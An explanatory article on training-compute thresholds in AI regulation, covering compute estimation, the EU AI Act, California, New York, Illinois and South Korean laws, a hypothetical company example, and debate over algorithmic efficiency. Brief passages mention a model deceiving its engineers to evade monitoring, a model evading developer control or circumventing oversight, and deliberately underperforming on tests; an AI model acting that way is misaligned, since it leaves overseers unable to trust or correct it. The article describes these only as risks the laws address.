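# AI safety advocacy and training-compute thresholds: can such rules constrain advanced AI?

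## What is a training-compute threshold, and why did AI safety campaigners ask for one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law or regulation. A company that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on extra legal duties. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 arithmetic operations, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, in a 2023 United States executive order and the state laws that adopted its figure.

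The campaigners who asked for training-compute thresholds worry mostly about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and about large-scale harm: help with biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer networks, and systems that escape human control. Only a few companies build the most capable of these models, and even their own engineers cannot fully predict what a new one will be able to do. A lawmaker who wants to regulate those companies, but not a hospital's scheduling software or a student's project, needs a way to decide which models the rules cover, preferably before they are built. The campaigners proposed doing this by counting the calculations used to train a model.

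### An amount of arithmetic, as distinct from a speed

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (floating point is how computers store numbers with a decimal point).

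Chip makers advertise a different quantity, the number of operations a chip can perform each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used in the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

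Journalists have often confused total operations with operations per second. CIO Dive, reporting on the 2023 order, and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a year later, gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The error matters because the same order also set a speed threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second, a million times lower than the misreported figure.

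### Two ways to estimate it

The first method starts from the model. For the language models now in use, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only the active ones count.) OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with a trillion active parameters would cross 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens.

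The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a good figure. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^19, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The 2023 order required owners to report clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second or more, so a cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in about a month.

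Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change how long the run takes. At 30% utilisation, the same run takes 39 days. At the original 40%, it takes about two weeks if the developer uses a coarser number format that doubles the chips' speed, although the number of operations stays the same.

A developer can use the first method before training begins, since it must plan the size of the model and the dataset anyway. The second method needs no access to the model. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider could therefore check a developer's figure without learning its trade secrets, because the provider knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

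### What goes into the count

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a large and varied body of data. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. Once the model is in use, each answer it produces takes additional compute, called inference compute. The amount per answer is small. For GPT-3, Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a trillionth of the compute used to train it. With hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute, but a training-compute threshold doesn't count any of it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model may then be more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because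 it also benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model.

There is no agreed standard for which of these phases belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that post-training usually added only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew, excluding a small robotics model), and that a new count for every fine-tuned version would create too much paperwork for developers. The AI Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024 the difference was minor, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and a 14% discrepancy amounted to five weeks of growth. But these percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, and may not hold for models whose developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

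### Scaling laws

The case for thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase training compute, together with the number of parameters and the amount of data. The error is measured as "loss", roughly how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A simple version of the curve is loss ≈ a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and researchers fit the constants a and b to experiments. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The curve is regular enough that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from much smaller models. Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, rather than about loss itself. Capabilities improve as loss falls, but less smoothly and with occasional jumps, and harm also depends on who uses the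 model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities and from capabilities to risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still think it is the best available tool for a first sorting of models.

### What a law can do with the number

The 2023 US executive order required companies training models above a compute threshold to tell the government what they were training and how their safety tests had gone. They could then continue. The EU's AI Act also imposes safety duties above its threshold, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. Some campaigners want a compute cap, which would ban training above a set amount.

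These uses place very different demands on the same number. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional its consequences should be. They would use a threshold to decide who must notify a regulator and examine a model closely, perhaps under some precautionary protections, and then use the results of the examination to decide which protections stay. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing. A cap prevents the model from being built, so no examination can show that it was harmless. Supporters of a cap therefore need a stronger argument than the one for reporting.

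### How the idea entered policy in 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Neither proposal included a number, so anyone who wanted to turn one into law had to define "more powerful" or "a certain scale".

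Proposals to fill this gap with compute soon followed. Pistillo and colleagues list the proposals made that year, and some of the early ones came from AI companies. On 22 May OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute", as a starting point for governing future systems. Three days later Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option available for defining which models to regulate. Academics and think tanks then proposed a national registry of large models and checks on the customers of cloud providers. Campaigners were therefore not alone in proposing a threshold, and some of the companies it would bind had suggested it before any government adopted it.

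President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could threaten national security. Companies had to describe their training plans, the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the Secretary worked out a better definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily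 on biological sequence data.

Officials said the 10^26 threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. One told reporters that it "will not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reports the same explanation from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a White House briefing. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, used about a fifth of the threshold amount. Epoch also estimated that compute was doubling every six months, a rate at which developers would reach the threshold in about 14 months. This explanation does not imply that danger begins at 10^26. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, called the threshold arbitrary, which is fair if it means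 that the figure was based on a forecast of the industry's next step and not on a measurement of risk.

The order was also vague about what would follow a report. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the tests. Others thought the government could use the same emergency powers to block the model, though it never did.

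### A few large developers, and nobody else

Campaigners liked the compute threshold because it left out many companies. Understanding AI explained in 2023 that defining the regulated models too broadly would burden small organisations with harmless models, while defining them too narrowly would let dangerous ones through. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind a 2024 safety bill that used the same figure, defended it in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as a clear way to exempt models that tests had already shown to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, acknowledged to ABC News that September that thresholds do not capture exactly what their supporters want them to, but said that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". In the comments gathered in *reactions to the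 executive order*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the compute threshold "the light-touch approach", arguing against those who would regulate only particular uses of AI.

The line could spare small developers because compute costs money. In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out how much. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a line is meant to reach. He assumed Nvidia's H100 chip running in a fast, low-precision format at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. On those terms 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark then added half again for bugs and failed runs:

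| Training compute | Chip rental | With Clark's allowance for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $69.4 million | $104 million |

Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU, with its lower threshold, would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

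Those are 2024 prices. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. On that trend, the computation Clark priced at $104 million would cost less than half that by late 2026. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations therefore protects small developers less each year. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, rejected the premise from the start, saying that limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" reflect a mistaken belief that only a handful of big companies will ever make the most capable models.

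In September 2024, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had yet reached 10^26, though some companies had probably begun building one. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (The White House, 2025). The order had stood for less than fifteen months, but state legislators had already copied its threshold into their own bills.

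## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what must a developer do after crossing it?

The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that give AI developers extra duties above a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the states. South Korea has a similar law. Developers who cross a threshold must assess the model's risks, publish or file documents about it, and report serious incidents. None of these laws forbids training a model above its threshold, but in the EU a regulator can order a developer to take the model off the market.

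### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Under the EU AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") must document the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable models, the provider must also test it and reduce its risks. Training compute helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk.

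The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a number. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It chose 10^23 because that is typical for a model with about a billion parameters and a large dataset. The figure is only an indication, so the definition excludes a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech, and it covers an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23.

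Providers of all general-purpose models mostly have to produce paperwork. Under the requirements listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

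The safety duties depend on the higher threshold. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this figure.

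Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice should often come before training starts, because the Commission expects providers to have estimated their training compute by then. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark scores or scores forecast from smaller models. It can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model still poses systemic risk even when its developer has the risk under control. The developer has to keep controlling it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and, if it accepts them,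 end on the day it informs the provider.

Rebuttal should get easier over time for models just above 10^25, because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. It also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 would have been close to the frontier in 2023 but is well behind by 2026, since the leading models use more than 10^26.

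The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Crossing the compute threshold is the usual way into the systemic-risk class, but a developer can't be sure of staying out by training with less compute.

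### What the provider of a systemic-risk model must do

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that the model's development, release or use could create. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

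The Article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which sets out more specific measures, or show that they comply in another way. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

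### How the EU counts compute

The Act's preamble counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, not only pre-training. The Commission's guidelines turn this into more specific rules:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
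| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the existing weights that a developer merges or builds into the model | Training a stronger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |

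The rule on discarded data can substantially increase the compute total. A developer that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Each operation counts as one, whatever its numerical precision.

The EU rules treat distillation more generously. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion active parameters, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, to write a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating the text takes 10^24 operations. If training the smaller model takes another 5 × 10^24, its total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold because it excludes the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger model.

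The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate the total, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. But it must keep monitoring its compute use afterwards and notify the Commission if it finds that the total has passed the threshold or will pass it.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

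Many companies adapt models that other developers trained. The Commission doesn't want each of these companies to take on a provider's duties, so it uses a relative threshold. A company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations.

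If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A company that exceeds this amount when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

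When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much it has been fine-tuned. The Commission counts the model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, so the developer must add later training to the running total. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold months after its release.

### California's SB 53

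California was the first US state to enact a safety law with a compute threshold. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold counts compute the developer intends to use, so the law's duties can begin when training starts.

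The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The text does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could count less computing power under California's law than under the EU's for the same model. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's very large model appears to be outside the California law, which defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use.

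SB 53 gives its heaviest duties to "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that each had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

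The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

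Each developer defines its own capability thresholds, chooses its own safeguards, and must then follow the framework it published. A company can face a penalty for breaking its framework, but the state does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company can comply by following a lax one. The main deterrent to a lax framework is that anyone can read it, apart from passages the company may redact to protect trade secrets or security.

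The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

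The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 thus has to publish reports and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it fails to do so. (Employees can still go to court over retaliation.)

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original bill applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports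 that the final version replaces this test with California's definition of a covered model. As in California, the $500 million revenue condition separates large developers from the rest.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. When Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $3 million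 for repeat violations.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. Large developers must send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Repeat violations carry a higher penalty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

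The main addition in Illinois is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly beyond the other two states. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks. The Illinois auditor compares a company's conduct with its stated protocols, so a good audit result does not mean that the protocols are strict enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028.

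Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. In effect, that includes every major frontier developer in the world. According to the same analysis, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 in 2026, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

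### South Korea, and a comparison

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies responsible for AI systems above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and to maintain a process for handling safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for any company able to train a model of that size.

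The EU and state rules compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | More than 10^25, rebuttable | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| **Revenue condition for the heaviest duties** | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| **Main duties** | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each release | File a disclosure; publish and follow a safety framework | File a disclosure; publish and follow a safety framework; commission an annual audit |
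| **Incident reports** | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Start** | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation; $3 million announced for repeats | Higher for repeat violations than for a first |

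### One developer, two thresholds

Tern, a hypothetical American company, earns $900 million a year and sells access to its models in the EU and throughout the United States. On 12 October 2026 it finalizes its plans for a model with 300 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Tern estimates that reinforcement learning and synthetic data will bring the total to 2.5 × 10^25.

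Tern now knows that the model will pass the EU threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 26 October, although training won't start until November. It may argue that the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to comply with the safety duties while it waits for an answer. It has no duties to the three US states for this model, whose training compute is well below 10^26 operations.

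Tern plans to release the model in the EU in spring 2027. By then it needs an EU representative, technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It must also have evaluated the model and addressed the systemic risks it found, and must continue this work for as long as the model is in use.

In May 2027 Tern decides to train a successor with a trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The successor comes from a new pre-training run, so the EU treats it as a new model, and Tern has two weeks to send another notification. Tern's other EU duties stay the same, because the Act has no further tier at 10^26.

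The larger change is in the United States. When training starts in June, Tern becomes a large frontier developer:

- In California, it must publish its safety framework. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. SB 53 does not require a separate notice that Tern has begun training a model of this size.
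- In New York, it files a disclosure with the Department of Financial Services and publishes its framework.
- In Illinois, it files a disclosure in 2027. The framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028.

Tern releases the successor in November 2027. By release day, Tern must have published the transparency report that California requires. The report can be part of the longer "system card" that AI companies often publish with a new model.

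Tern's duty to report incidents varies by jurisdiction. Suppose hackers copy the successor's weights in September, before its release, and nobody is hurt. Tern must tell the AI Office, because the Commission counts serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights, as serious incidents. In California, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Tern has nothing to report there yet. Suppose instead that Tern's engineers find that the model has been deceiving them to evade their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California requires a report within 15 days, even if no harm has followed. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours if their definitions also cover the event.

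### No ban on training, and limited reach inside the company

Tern never needs permission to train at any point in this sequence. The EU's strongest power is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market, which would end sales in the EU but not in itself stop Tern from developing the model further. The state laws rely on disclosure. Akerman compares SB 315 to US securities law, which requires companies to inform investors without judging whether their shares are a good buy. SB 315 likewise gives Illinois no express power to decide which models are acceptable.

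A company could set its own limit. If Tern's framework promised to halt development when a model reached a certain capability, breaking that promise would violate SB 53, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Tern could also rewrite the framework if it published the change and its reasons. The compute threshold would matter only because crossing it made Tern subject to the law.

Disclosure at release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps to itself, which could still be stolen or escape the company's control. California's SB 53 partly covers such models. The developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must send the state summaries of its internal-risk assessments. Incident reports and whistleblower protections also apply before release, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only when the developer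 makes a model available to a third party. The risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may know nothing about an unreleased model that the state has information on. Illinois also requires the framework to cover internal use and requires developers to send summaries to its emergency management agency. New York's amended act follows California's closely, so developers should expect similar duties there.

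The EU's position is less clear. Its rules apply to models that a company places on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then, so IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* treats such models as outside the Act. But the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If a developer intends to release a model, its duties also begin well before release, with the notification and the assessment of risks from development.

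It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own research, perhaps to help design the next model, and never intends to sell. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but in its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission takes the view that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. That view is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes research models altogether. The Commission's interpretation guides its enforcement but does not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

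## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

Training compute is a good guide to which models are the most capable when they are trained, but a much poorer guide to which are dangerous. It also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. It outscored GPT-4, which was less than two years older and had taken roughly six times as many operations to train.

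Most critics of compute thresholds worry about dangerous models that fall below them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, likewise says that a training threshold works only as long as the models below it are not dangerous. Researchers disagree about how well compute thresholds meet that condition. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour the thresholds if lawmakers design them well, some would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside other measures.

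### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler make the most detailed case for compute. Their most important and most disputed claim is that compute tracks capability, as the scaling laws suggest. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although further scaling restored the usual pattern on several of them. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so their failures affect more people. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, likewise bases its defence on the record of language models, the best of which have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

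Training compute is also easy to measure, and it keeps its meaning over the years, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly full marks.

A developer also knows before training starts how much compute it will use. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a law that relied only on test results could not impose duties until training was well under way, when thieves might already have copied the weights.

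Outsiders can check a compute figure against a cloud provider's records, whereas checking a claim about capabilities requires access to the model and the expertise to repeat the tests. This advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because regulators work from developers' own figures, and a company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider whose records could confirm them.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. But with a given set of training methods, it can't use less compute without making the model less capable. Finally, the cost of compute keeps small firms and universities below a high threshold, at least for now.

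### A filter for deciding what to examine

Heim and Koessler call a compute threshold an "initial filter" and don't claim that compute measures danger. Regulators in other fields already use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

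The examination that follows can cover factors that compute doesn't measure, such as the model's safeguards, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Heim and Koessler would keep compute out of most AI law. A biased hiring tool or a copyright violation can do harm at any scale, so the rules against them should apply regardless of training compute.

The examination can correct a false alarm, but if the filter lets a dangerous model through, there is usually no examination at all. (The EU's power to designate a model below 10^25 is an exception, but the Commission must first notice the model.)

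### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods and data. The models just below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. The table shows how much compute a later developer would need to match it, if the requirement fell 3, 6 or 16 times a year:

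| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

In every row, a developer could match the capability within about two years using less compute than the EU threshold. In the last row, matching it after three years would take less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

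Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year, but it covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Estimates from 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch, put many models on a common capability scale and estimated about sixfold a year. For only the most efficient models of their time, it estimated about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

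The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute, which is what matters most for a threshold. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author picked out the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

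Those lines are based on very few models. At a score of 45, the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. At 50, it is based on only two points and falls about twofold a year. If the 60-fold rate held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 4.6 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip could perform in less than three weeks. That is hard to believe, and the author doesn't simply extend the trend. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

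A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its method unreliable, arguing that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks and that newer models make up for lower training compute by using more compute per answer. When asked for a forecast, the critic still expected the training compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold in the next year, but warned that this would overstate real progress. The two sides disagreed more about the method than about the likely size of the fall.

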